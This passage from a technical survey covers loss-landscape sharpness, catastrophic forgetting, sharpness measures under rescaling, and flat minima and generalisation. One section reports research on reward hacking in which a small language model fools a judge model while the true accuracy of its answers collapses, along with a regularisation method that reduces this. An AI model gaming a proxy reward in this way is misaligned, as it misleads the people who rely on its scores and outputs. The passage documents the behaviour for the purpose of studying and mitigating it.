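Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, looked for the same relationship in Llama-2, an open language model with seven billion weights. They used three skill tasks (one of school science questions and two of commonsense questions) and three safety tasks (recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark). For each of the nine pairs of skill and safety tasks, they trained the model for 100 steps on one task and then 100 on the other, in both orders.

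When the safety task came first, the model lost an average of 17.9 percentage points on it while learning the skill, compared with a loss of 3.8 points when the skill came first. Accuracy fell most on the stereotype questions, from about 98% to 51% after one of the commonsense tasks.

Ung and colleagues then estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, after the first task. It was markedly higher for the toxicity and stereotype tasks than for the skills. The third safety task had lower curvature and was forgotten less. In a linear fit, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in later forgetting (R² = 0.85).

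That fit rests on only six tasks, with the curvature estimated from 50 examples each. The tasks also differ in format and difficulty, and either difference could make a task both sharp and easy to forget. A better test is to change the curvature of one task and measure forgetting. Ung and colleagues approximated this by varying the learning rate on the first task, since a higher rate should lead to a flatter minimum. Higher rates reduced forgetting for two of the safety tasks but increased it for the toxicity task, perhaps because training at the lowest rate had not converged. Raising the learning rate on the second task increased forgetting, as expected from the distance factor.

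The earlier experiments on basins in language models are consistent with this, as harmless fine-tuning could stay inside a basin while harmful fine-tuning quickly left it.

### Flattening the loss for each task

If both factors matter, a method can act on both. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that must learn new classes of image from a handful of examples. Its baseline was a network that stops training after its initial classes and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average features. This baseline beat every published method it was compared with, including one that trained on all the data together. Because its weights did not change after the initial classes, the distance in the limit on forgetting was zero.

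Their own method first trains on the initial classes under random weight shifts of at most b per weight, which favours a flat region. During later tasks, if a weight moves more than b, the method returns it to that limit. They report that this outperformed earlier methods on three image datasets.

The cap applies to each weight separately, so it allows a much longer move in a single direction than the random shifts cover, as with the language-model basins. Training that pushed steadily in a steep direction could therefore leave the flat region without exceeding the cap, although learning from a few examples takes few steps.

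Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, flatten the loss during every task instead. C-Flat adds two penalties to the loss: the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ, which SAM also penalises, and ρ times the largest gradient norm within that radius. At a minimum with sharpness λ, these are about ½λρ² and λρ², so both are smaller where curvature is lower. Bian and colleagues added the gradient penalty because minimising SAM's criterion alone can lead to a sharper minimum if its loss is slightly lower. Each step takes four backward passes, compared with one for ordinary SGD.

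C-Flat was tested with seven existing continual-learning methods on six sequences of image classes. It raised accuracy in 39 of the 42 comparisons, by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 points depending on the sequence. In the one method whose curvature was measured, C-Flat lowered the largest eigenvalue from 67 to 28 at epoch 50 and from 21 to 6 at epoch 150.

These are large reductions in curvature for modest gains in accuracy, and the gains are not concentrated on the old classes, as the limit on forgetting would imply. In Bian and colleagues' results for three methods, C-Flat raised accuracy by 0.8, 1.1 and 2.9 points on the old classes and by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.0 points on the new ones. The new classes gained more in two of the three cases, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from better learning rather than less forgetting.

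*Beyond Sharpness* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a successor from a different group, argues that SAM and C-Flat look for sharpness partly in the wrong direction. Both methods move uphill along the minibatch gradient, which combines noise with the direction training needs to take. The paper's method, FLAD, first subtracts a fixed share of a running average of past gradients from this gradient, so the uphill move mostly follows the noise.

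The experiments compared four methods for finding flat regions, using each with six continual-learning methods on four sequences of tasks, with three runs per combination. The table summarises the run averages for these 24 settings. Accuracy on all the tasks so far was measured after each new task, then averaged over the sequence. GAM is an earlier method that penalises only the gradient length.

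| Method | Average change in accuracy | The same without the largest outlier | Comparisons below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | +0.9 | +0.5 | 3 |
| GAM | 0.0 | +0.1 | 6 |
| C-Flat | +0.8 | +0.5 | 6 |
| FLAD | +1.6 | +1.2 | 0 |

In the one outlier pairing, SAM, C-Flat and FLAD each improved accuracy by 8.5 to 10 points. Without that pairing, C-Flat does no better than SAM and falls below the baseline more often, so its extra gradient penalty seems to add little. FLAD's advantage is more consistent, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced it. On the shortest sequence, results varied between runs by several points, more than most of the gains. Accuracy over all tasks also depends on both forgetting and how well the network first learned each task.

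### A smooth loss and a jagged reward

In continual learning, both surfaces are at least training losses of the same kind. In control problems, they can differ much more. Behaviour cloning, for example, trains a network to copy an expert's actions, using a loss that compares the network's action with the expert's in one situation at a time. Once the network is in control, though, each action determines the next situation it faces.

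Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to control a simulated two-legged walker by imitating an expert, which was also a trained network. The imitators learned from 900 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. Block and colleagues tested the walker after every update between training steps 40,000 and 50,000. Its total reward could swing by more than half of the maximum from one update to the next, while the imitation loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

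They also moved the weights by small amounts along the gradients of two random minibatches. The imitation loss around these points was nearly linear, but the reward was jagged at every scale they plotted.

In a simplified version of their explanation, the expert holds the walker's lean constant, and the imitator makes an error e that multiplies the lean by 1 + e at each step. Imitators with e = −0.01 and e = +0.01 have the same squared error on the expert's recordings, but over 1,000 steps the lean shrinks to 0.00004 of its original size with the first and grows 21,000-fold with the second. A tiny update from the first to the second therefore leaves the loss the same but makes the walker fall over. Block and colleagues prove a version of this in which the lost reward can grow exponentially with episode length while the imitation loss stays small.

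To find the cause of the swings, they tried 278 variations of the training. Different network sizes and architectures, standard regularisation, and an unlimited supply of fresh expert data didn't remove the swings. Larger batches, a lower learning rate, and especially a running average of the weights reduced them, and all three reduce the effect of gradient noise.

Block and colleagues analysed a model in which the reward drops sharply once a weight is more than a certain distance from its best value. Combining this with the one-weight model of constant noise shows how a flat training loss can lower the reward. One example has a loss of ½hx², a learning rate of 0.1, a noise variance of 1, and a sharp drop in reward whenever x is more than 0.3 from zero.

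| Curvature h of the training loss | Long-run excess loss | Typical distance of x from zero | Share of steps at which the walker falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.71 | 67% |

The two excess losses are almost the same, so monitoring the loss would not reveal the problem. But the flatter loss pulls the weight back more weakly, and the weight spends most of its time over the cliff. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as it roughly is in ordinary SGD, flatness makes no difference, because the weight spreads equally far in both cases and is over the cliff at 18% to 19% of steps. Averaging the last 1,000 positions keeps the weight well away from the cliff at h = 1, but at h = 0.1 the averaged weight would still be over it about a third of the time.

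The swings were much milder for simulated four-legged and human-shaped bodies, and Block and colleagues chose the two-legged walker for their main experiments partly because it showed the swings clearly. They also looked for the effect in a language model with 270 million weights trained on simple children's stories, where each generated word becomes part of the input for the next. Saved models only a few updates apart continued the same story differently. In one version a boy and his dog share a ball, and a few updates later they fight over it. This shows that small weight changes can alter the text, but not that they make it worse.

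### Cliffs in the reward surface

The largest eigenvalue of a Hessian is a poor description of such a surface, which may not have a Hessian. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, examine policies that run for ever, with each step's cost counting for slightly less than the one before. Let γ be the discount per step, and suppose that two runs with slightly different starting points separate by a factor of e^s per step. If s is smaller than −ln γ, the discount wins and a small change in the start causes a proportionally small change in total cost. If s is larger, they can guarantee only that the change in cost is at most proportional to a power p of the change in the start, where

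p = −ln γ / s

The same result holds for changes in the policy's weights. With γ = 0.99 and runs that separate by 2% per step, p is about ½. Shrinking a weight change by a factor of 100 may then shrink the change in cost by only a factor of 10, so the slope grows without limit at smaller scales and there is no gradient to follow.

This is a worst case, and they give an example that reaches it. They also note that the cost surface is smooth if the run has a fixed length and the physics is differentiable. But a smooth surface can still be extremely steep, and contact between a foot and the ground is often not differentiable in a simulator.

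The direction of an update matters for reward as well as for training loss. In 2022, Ryan Sullivan and colleagues plotted the reward surfaces of 27 standard reinforcement-learning environments. They found frequent cliffs (sudden large drops in reward) along the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, but not along random directions. A2C, a simple training algorithm, often went over these cliffs. PPO, a common algorithm that removes the incentive for large policy changes in one update, tended to avoid them.

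*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers part of an explanation. It trained agents on twelve simulated control tasks with PPO and soft actor-critic, another common algorithm. As in supervised learning, a few directions had far higher curvature than the rest, the gradients lay mainly in those directions, and the directions changed slowly. But the study measured the curvature of the training losses, which differ from the reward the agent collects, so it can't show whether the cliffs lie in the same directions.

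### Flatness of the reward itself

The evidence is more favourable when the reward is flat in weight space. In 2025 Lee and Yoon argued that if small changes to a policy's weights leave the reward the same, small disturbances to its actions should also do little harm, because changing the weights is one way of changing the actions. Their argument assumes that the reward is constant within some distance of the optimum.

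*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the reward fall by a limited amount, and applies the result to language models. Developers often train these models to raise a score from a proxy, such as a model of human preferences or another language model acting as a judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises this score by exploiting the proxy's mistakes while the quality of its answers falls. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of the starting model but slows learning.

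Ackermann and colleagues suggest that hacked answers often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy. If two answers are nearly the same, their true quality should be similar. A proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. They turn this into a lower limit on the proxy's error. Suppose the true reward changes by at most m between two similar answers, the proxy changes by more than K, and the policy produces such pairs with probability P. The proxy's loss, measured by how well it predicts which of two answers people prefer, then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

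2(σ(K) − σ(m))² · P

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. With K = 2, m = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. A policy at a flat maximum produces fewer such pairs, which removes this source of error.

To reach flatter maxima, they penalise the squared length of the gradient, a method called gradient regularisation. Computing the exact gradient of this penalty would require second derivatives. Instead they take one gradient g at the current weights and another, g′, after a small move of ε·g, and use

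g + (γ/2) · (g′ − g)/ε

in place of the ordinary gradient, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. (This is the form for minimising a loss, which here is the negative reward.) If γ = 2ε, the expression reduces to g′, the gradient at the uphill point. That is a SAM step without SAM's fixed radius.

Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in all three settings tested: summarising posts with a learned model of preferences, solving mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, and solving them with a language model as judge. Summaries from models trained with gradient regularisation won more comparisons judged by a GPT model, and the models trained on the rule-based reward no longer focused on getting the answer's format right.

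The judge experiment is the clearest case of hacking. A model with half a billion weights answered grade-school mathematics problems, and a model with 1.5 billion weights, which had the correct answers, judged its responses. The gradient became longer as the first model began to fool the judge, and the share of answers that were actually correct collapsed. With gradient regularisation, accuracy did not collapse and the final model was better.

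The rise in gradient length doesn't show whether the longer gradients or the hacking came first, since finding an exploitable answer may itself lengthen a model's gradients. The intervention is stronger evidence, but the penalty also shortens and redirects updates. Slower progress towards a flawed proxy could reduce hacking even if flatness played no role. Comparing the methods at the same proxy score would help separate these explanations. Ackermann and colleagues also found that periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model led to flatter regions, where the proxy was more accurate. They regard this as an indirect form of the same regularisation.

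Their theory covers policies whose actions are continuous numbers with Gaussian noise, so it does not directly apply to language models, which choose among discrete words. There is no agreed measure of the distance between two answers. The theory also limits only the errors due to narrow peaks in the proxy reward. If a judge gives full marks to any answer in a confident tone, the proxy reward has a broad, flat region of high values, and a penalty on the gradient does not push the model out of it.

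## How sharpness should be measured

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, but their sharpness can differ by any factor. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that give the same value at all of these settings. Such a measure suits predictions about performance on new data, which is the same for all of these settings, but not predictions about damage from an update, because the same update rule can change the function very differently at each setting.

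### Rescaling a network without changing its function

In the two-weight network, multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number changes the curvature but not the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the same kind of rescaling works in networks with ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next doesn't affect any prediction.

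If the first layer's weights are multiplied by α and the second layer's are divided by α, the curvatures of the first layer's weights are divided by α² and those of the second layer's are multiplied by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, choosing α can therefore make its largest eigenvalue and its trace arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can increase most of the eigenvalues this way. For example, if the Hessian has 5,000 non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 100 weights, rescaling can make at least 4,900 of those eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

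The worst loss within a fixed radius is also an unreliable measure of sharpness. At (0.1, 10), a move of length 0.1 can set the first weight to zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and the loss rises to 0.5. Within the same radius around (1, 1), the loss rises by at most 0.011.

Rescaling can't flatten a minimum without limit, however. On the valley floor of the two-weight network, the curvature w1² + w2² is never below 2. For chains of single weights, *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that each connected valley has a single flattest point, whose sharpness grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain. The limit disappears if the network uses weight normalisation, which stores a weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector v. Only the direction of v matters, so making v ten times longer changes no output and divides the curvature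 with respect to v by 100. Every minimum, including those that do badly on new data, then has equivalents as flat as one likes.

The objection is serious for any explanation of generalisation that relies on raw curvature, but ordinary training may not reach the rescaled networks. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, breaks the symmetry. A penalty of ½·0.01·(w1² + w2²) adds 0.01 to the loss at (1, 1) and 0.08 at (4, 0.25), and the second point is no longer a minimum. Training from there at a learning rate of 0.1 moves along the valley and lowers the curvature to about 2.1 within about 1,600 steps.

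### What rescaling does to an update

Gradient descent is itself sensitive to the rescaling, which, by Dinh and colleagues' formulas, divides the slope for w1 by α and multiplies the slope for w2 by α. This is why one plain step on the wrong label of 6 raised the loss by 0.16 at (1, 1) and by 8.3 at (4, 0.25), although the two networks computed the same function before the step. The highest stable learning rate is 1 at the first point and about 0.12 at the second. Ginsburg likewise related flatness to the stability of training and did not address generalisation.

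The damage would be equal only if the learning rates changed along with the weights. Suppose that, at (4, 0.25), w1 had 16 times the usual learning rate of 0.05 and w2 had a sixteenth of it. The bad step would then add 1 to w1 and 0.0625 to w2. The output would be 5 × 0.3125 = 1.5625, the same as after the bad step from (1, 1). Curvature predicts damage when it is measured in the coordinates in which the optimiser takes its steps, which for plain gradient descent are the weights themselves.

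Adam uses different coordinates. An optimiser that divides the slope for weight i by a positive number pᵢ takes the same steps as plain gradient descent on the variables √pᵢ·wᵢ. Dinh and colleagues' general formula for a change of coordinates at a minimum then turns each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ into

Hᵢⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ)

For Adam without momentum, pᵢ is √vᵢ, where v is Adam's running average of squared gradients. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the preconditioned curvatures.

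With the ordinary noise from targets of 0.9 and 1.1, √v is 0.1·w2 for the first weight and 0.1·w1 for the second. The largest preconditioned curvature is then 10·(w1 + w2), which is 20 at (1, 1) and 42.5 at (4, 0.25). This reduces the ratio between the two points from eight to about two. Dividing by v instead of √v would make the curvature 200 at both points. Rescaling therefore affects Adam too, but less than it affects plain gradient descent.

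### Measures that depend on the scale of the weights

Four common measures of sharpness treat all steps of the same length in weight space alike, whichever weights they change. Rotating the weight space does not affect these measures, but rescaling a layer does.

At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian determines how much a small step of a given length can raise the loss. The trace determines how much small random steps raise the loss on average when the noise is equally strong in every weight, as it is in differentially private training.

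Sharpness measures based only on the Hessian, such as its largest eigenvalue, ignore growth in the loss beyond second order. On the surface y² + x²y⁴, every point with y = 0 is a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2. But moving y by 1 raises the loss by 1 from (0, 0) and by 10 from (3, 0). *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) uses a surface of this kind to argue that a definition of flatness has to include higher-order growth.

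The other two measures avoid this problem because they use moves of a chosen size. The worst rise within radius ρ is the highest loss within that radius minus L(w). SAM tries to minimise that highest loss. The average rise under random noise is the mean of L(w + d) − L(w), where d is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. For small moves from a minimum, the worst rise is about ½ρ²λmax and the average rise is about ½σ²·trace(H).

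Average-case and worst-case sharpness behave differently away from a minimum, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The slope cancels out of the average rise in loss, but at a small radius ρ it dominates the worst rise, which is then about ρ times the length of the gradient. Language models usually stop training well short of a minimum, so for them worst-case sharpness at a small radius may mostly measure gradient length.

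For outsized updates, a sharpness measure with a chosen radius ρ has a practical advantage, because an engineer can set ρ to the length of a real bad step. The result is still the increase in loss in the worst direction, which may not be the direction of the bad step.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

A sharpness measure that is invariant to rescaling the weights has to combine curvature with something that rescaling changes in the opposite way. But invariance alone doesn't make a measure sound. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as desirable but not required, since rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the network's function.

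**Adaptive sharpness** uses the size of each weight. It is the worst or average rise in loss when the allowed change in each weight is proportional to that weight's size. For small moves it is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, or the trace, of the matrix with entries

Hᵢⱼ·|wᵢ|·|wⱼ|

Multiplying a weight by α divides its row and column of H by α and multiplies |wᵢ| by α, so the product stays the same. This invariance covers the main rescalings in image classifiers and, approximately, in transformers.

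Adaptive sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes proportional to each weight's size, but neither gradient descent nor Adam makes such changes. The closest practical case is rounding, since storing a model in BF16 changes each weight by up to about 0.4% of its size. Adaptive sharpness also holds a weight of exactly zero fixed, although a gradient step can move it as easily as any other.

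The measure also falls as a classifier becomes more confident. In a linear model with two classes and one correctly classified example, raising the score margin from 2 to 20 lowers the adaptive curvature from 0.42 to less than 0.000001, although the predicted class stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this by dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

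**Relative flatness**, from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), multiplies curvature by the size of the weights for a single layer. Researchers often use a simplified version for the last layer, which *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) writes as

|W|² · average of (1 − |p|²)·|φ|²

where |W|² is the sum of the layer's squared weights, φ is the layer's input for one example and p is the list of predicted probabilities. If rescaling doubles φ and halves W, the product is unchanged.

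The simplified version still changes under other edits that preserve the function. Adding the same row of numbers to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities don't change, but |W|² does. With one input feature and two classes, weights of 1 and −1 have a sum of squares of 2, while the equivalent weights 2 and 0 have 4. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) removes this ambiguity by discounting the part that the rows share. On fully trained CIFAR-10 networks the correction made little difference, though the common practice of fixing one class's weights at zero changed the uncorrected value about twofold. The paper also cautions that a measure built from curvature alone misses part of the change in a single example's loss, because an example can have a nonzero slope even at a minimum, where the slopes average to zero over the training set.

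*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) calls relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, wᵀGw, state of the art. G is the Fisher information matrix, whose entry for each pair of weights is the average product of the slopes of the model's log-probabilities with respect to those two weights. Where G and the Hessian H agree, the Fisher–Rao norm is proportional to the loss's curvature as every weight grows by the same percentage.

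**Fisher-based sharpness** divides by G instead of multiplying by it. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define it as

trace(G⁻¹H)

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of coordinates multiplies G and H by the same factors, which cancel in the trace of G⁻¹H. The largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H sets the stability limit for natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by G⁻¹.

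The proof requires G to be invertible, but in the two-weight network it isn't, because moving along the valley floor doesn't change any output. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries of G, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and they acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant.

The measure trace(G⁻¹H) can also fail to distinguish sharp minima from flat ones. Shoham and colleagues prove that G equals H if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the real frequencies, and if its errors and uncertainty are unrelated to the slopes and curvature of its outputs. If G is also invertible, the trace then equals the number of weights at every minimum. The generalisation bound of Ahmed and colleagues does not support the measure either. They say the bound rises with sharpness, but in their printed formula it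 falls.

**Soft rank** counts directions instead of measuring how steep they are. With eigenvalues λᵢ and a weight-decay coefficient a, it is the sum of

λᵢ / (λᵢ + a)

so a direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is far above a, and as nearly 0 if it is far below.

The reason for counting curved directions comes from statistics. Suppose n examples determine a single weight with curvature h. If the model is calibrated, the fitted weight misses its ideal value by a random amount with variance 1/(nh). The loss on new data then rises by ½h/(nh) = 1/(2n) on average, because h cancels. Fitting the sample also lowers the training loss by about the same amount, so each curved direction adds about 1/n to the generalisation gap, however steep it is. Shoham and colleagues prove that with small weight decay and many examples, the expected gap approaches the soft rank divided by n, under the same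 conditions as for G and H. For models that are not calibrated, they multiply this value by the ratio of error to uncertainty, which cannot be determined from a network that has overfitted its training data.

The same calculation shows why the measure of sharpness has to depend on its purpose. Someone who wanted to estimate the ideal weights would prefer a sharp minimum, because the variance 1/(nh) is smaller there.

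Soft rank is close to useless for predicting the harm from a bad update. In the million-weight example, with ten curvatures of 100 and the rest equal to 0.001, the soft rank is about 90,900 at a = 0.01, and almost all of that comes from the flat directions. Raising the ten steep curvatures from 100 to 1,000 would make the same step along them ten times as harmful but change the soft rank by less than 0.001.

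**Rényi sharpness**, which Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026) introduce in *Rényi Sharpness*, measures how unevenly the curvature is spread within one layer. Divide the eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The measure, for an adjustable order s other than 1, is

−(1/(1 − s)) · log Σ pᵢˢ

With s = ½, two equal eigenvalues give −0.69 and eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give −0.47, so a less even spread counts as sharper. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels out of the shares. But eigenvalues of 9,000 and 1,000 also give −0.47, although a step of the same length raises the loss a thousand times as much as it does with 9 and 1. The measure can also change when a single neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled by inverse factors, which preserves the function but rescales only part of each layer.

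The table compares the measures at two points where the two-weight network computes the same function.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (4, 0.25) | Change in the weights that it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 16 | Worst small step of a given length |
| Trace | 2 | 16 | Small random noise, equal in every weight |
| Worst rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.081 | Worst step of up to that length |
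| Average rise, noise of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.080 | Random noise of that size |
| Largest preconditioned eigenvalue | 20 | 42.5 | Worst small step in Adam's coordinates |
| Adaptive sharpness (eigenvalue) | 2 | 2 | Changes proportional to each weight |
| Relative flatness, second weight | 1 | 1 | Changes proportional to one layer |
| Fisher-based sharpness (diagonal) | 2 | 2 | Steps divided by squared slopes |
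| Soft rank, a = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.999 | None |
| Rényi sharpness, per layer | 0 | 0 | None |

With plain gradient descent, the wrong label did 53 times as much damage at the second point as at the first, and only sharpness measures that differ between the two points can explain why.

### Volume and directions of zero curvature

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber originally defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of similar error, which suggests measuring the region's volume. Dinh and colleagues proved that this fails in ReLU networks, where the region around every non-trivial minimum has infinite volume. In the two-weight network, the points with a loss below 0.005 form a band around the valley floor. The band gets narrower as w1 grows, but so slowly that its total area is infinite. The points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) lie in the same band, so its area can't distinguish them.

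In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) proposed counting the dimensions of the valley floor instead. Each training example imposes one condition on the weights, so a network with N weights and k examples usually has a floor of at least N − k dimensions. The floor can have more if the gradients of the outputs on different examples are linearly dependent. In the two-weight network, adding a second example with input 2 and target 2 imposes no new condition, because its gradient is parallel to the first one's. Hebbar argued that such dependence arises when an early layer discards information that distinguishes two inputs. Their gradients are then identical in all later layers.

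Hebbar expected training to favour floors with more dimensions, because they should collect weights from a larger surrounding region. But in his first experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four data points, the number of dimensions was a poor predictor of which solution training found. In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq objected that a prior over the weights makes the volume finite, and that the steepness of the remaining directions could then matter a great deal. Another commenter thought that low rank and lost information were nearly equivalent.

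*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* drops the Hessian for a different reason. When the network fits its data perfectly, the Hessian of a squared-error loss depends only on the Jacobian J, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each weight, so one may as well study J directly. The related matrix JJᵀ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a step on one example moves the output on another. For updates, this is much the same as curvature. In the two-weight network with an input of 1, the single entry of JJᵀ is w1² + w2², which is the sharpness.

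A reply to that post defended the idea of breadth but not the use of the Hessian to measure it. It relied on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of models that includes neural networks, in which the best weights have directions of zero curvature. For example, the losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, so no measure based on second derivatives there can distinguish them, even though w⁶ is broader near the bottom.

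The theory asks how fast the volume of good weights shrinks. Within a bounded region around a minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest. For small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ∝ ε^c

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent c is the learning coefficient (the technical name is real log canonical threshold). An ordinary bowl with d curved directions has c = d/2, so 2c acts as an effective number of dimensions. For a loss of w²ᵏ, c is 1/(2k). Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the good region tenfold for w², about threefold for w⁴ and about twofold for w⁶.

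Several degenerate directions can also meet at one point. At the origin of the loss w1⁴·w2⁶, the local learning coefficient is 1/6, the smaller of the values for the two factors (1/4 and 1/6). Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues would show only that both directions are flat.

Watanabe's results apply to a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. With n examples, such a learner prefers the region with the lowest value of roughly

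n·L + c·ln n

where L is the loss there. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient of 10 instead of 50. The learner favours it until there are about 43,000 examples and then switches to the more accurate one. Its expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about c/n, which for an ordinary bowl gives the same 1/(2n) per direction as the soft-rank calculation.

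The learning coefficient does not change under any smooth change of coordinates, because the change multiplies small volumes by a nearly constant factor and leaves the exponent alone. It is ½ everywhere on the valley floor of the two-weight network. But the constant in front of ε^c varies along the floor because it depends on the curvature. The band of weights with a loss below 0.005 is almost three times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, 0.25). A bad update has a definite size, so this constant affects how much damage it does.

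A low quadratic coefficient at a minimum protects only against small steps. The loss w⁴ has a quadratic coefficient of zero at its minimum, w = 0. A step of 0.1 from there raises it by 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for w², but a step of 3 raises it by 81, compared with 9 for w².

SGD is also not a Bayesian learner. The reply concedes this, but its author sees mathematical and empirical reasons to think the Bayesian quantities still matter. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) doubts that volume is a fundamental explanation. It attributes volume to simplicity bias, the tendency of simple functions to have far more weight settings than complex ones. On that account, good solutions occupy a large volume when the function to be learned is simple.

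### Whether weight-space geometry can be a cause

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) takes the rescaling objection furthest. A change that leaves every prediction the same can make the Hessian a hundred times larger, as moving from (1, 1) to about (14.1, 0.07) does in the two-weight network. Bennett concludes that a geometry anyone can manufacture this way "cannot be the cause of anything".

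Bennett's proposed alternative is weakness, a property of the function. An earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), defines the weakness of a statement as the number of its possible completions. With three yes-or-no facts, a statement that settles one is compatible with four complete descriptions, and one that settles two is compatible with two. Among the functions that fit the training data, a learner should prefer the one that rules out the least.

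Bennett compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. Weakness correlated with generalisation at 0.374 on handwritten digits and 0.384 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The correlation for sharpness on digits was −0.226. If this is also a correlation with generalisation, sharper networks tended to generalise somewhat worse, as the usual claim about flat minima predicts. Bennett's evidence would then favour weakness as the stronger predictor without showing that flatness is irrelevant.

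Bennett also reports that, on the digits, large batches' advantage in generalisation fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. Bennett argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data must be a confounder. But the effect of a real cause also fades with more data, because the generalisation gap itself shrinks. If the advantage were proportional to 1/n, thirty times as much data would cut 1.6% to about 0.05%, not far from the 0.02% Bennett found.

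Defenders of flatness can also answer that the objection applies only to some formulas for sharpness. Adaptive sharpness and the learning coefficient don't change under the rescaling, and *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing the symmetries that preserve the function. Weakness doesn't depend on the weights, but it does depend on the language used to count completions.

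Another answer is that a good network may have a sharp copy that training never reaches. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimated the volumes of minima and found sharp ones that generalise well but that training rarely finds, though this changes with the amount of data. If so, flatness could still help determine which function training produces.

Loss geometry does have some causal effect. At a learning rate of 0.13, plain gradient descent recovers from a tiny disturbance at (1, 1) but not at (4, 0.25), even though the two networks make identical predictions. Only their positions in weight space can account for the difference.

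## Whether flat minima do better on new data

The points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) in the two-weight network give the same output for every input, so they do equally well on new data, whatever their sharpness. Larger networks can fit the same training data with different functions, some of which do badly on new data. The usual claim is that the flatter of two such networks tends to do better. The best-known arguments for it are based on the number of bits needed to store the weights and the effect of adding random noise to them, and each needs an assumption besides flatness.

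### Storing a network in fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified with less precision. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) connects this to the principle that models with shorter descriptions do better on new data.

Suppose someone rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. The rounding errors have a variance of Δ²/12, so the loss rises on average by about

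trace(H) · Δ²/24

At a quarter of the trace, Δ can double for the same rise in loss, which saves one bit per weight.

Short descriptions help because K bits can pick out only 2ᴷ different networks, and with few candidates it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. If the code was chosen before anyone saw the data, then with 95% confidence the test error exceeds the training error by at most

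√((0.69·K + 3)/(2n))

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a description of 1,000 bits limits the gap to about 8 percentage points. Beyond about 144,000 bits the limit is over 100% and therefore useless.

The million-weight network from the earlier sections has a trace of about 2,000. Allowing a rise in loss of 0.01 makes Δ about 0.011. A weight between −1 and 1 then takes 7.5 bits, and the whole network takes 7.5 million. Flatness alone would reduce this to 144,000 bits only if the trace fell by a factor of more than 20,000. The argument therefore works only if the network is compressible for some further reason, such as most of its weights being zero.

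A sharp minimum can also have a short description. For example, the two-weight network at (4, 0.25) can be described as returning its input, no matter how precisely its weights must be stored.

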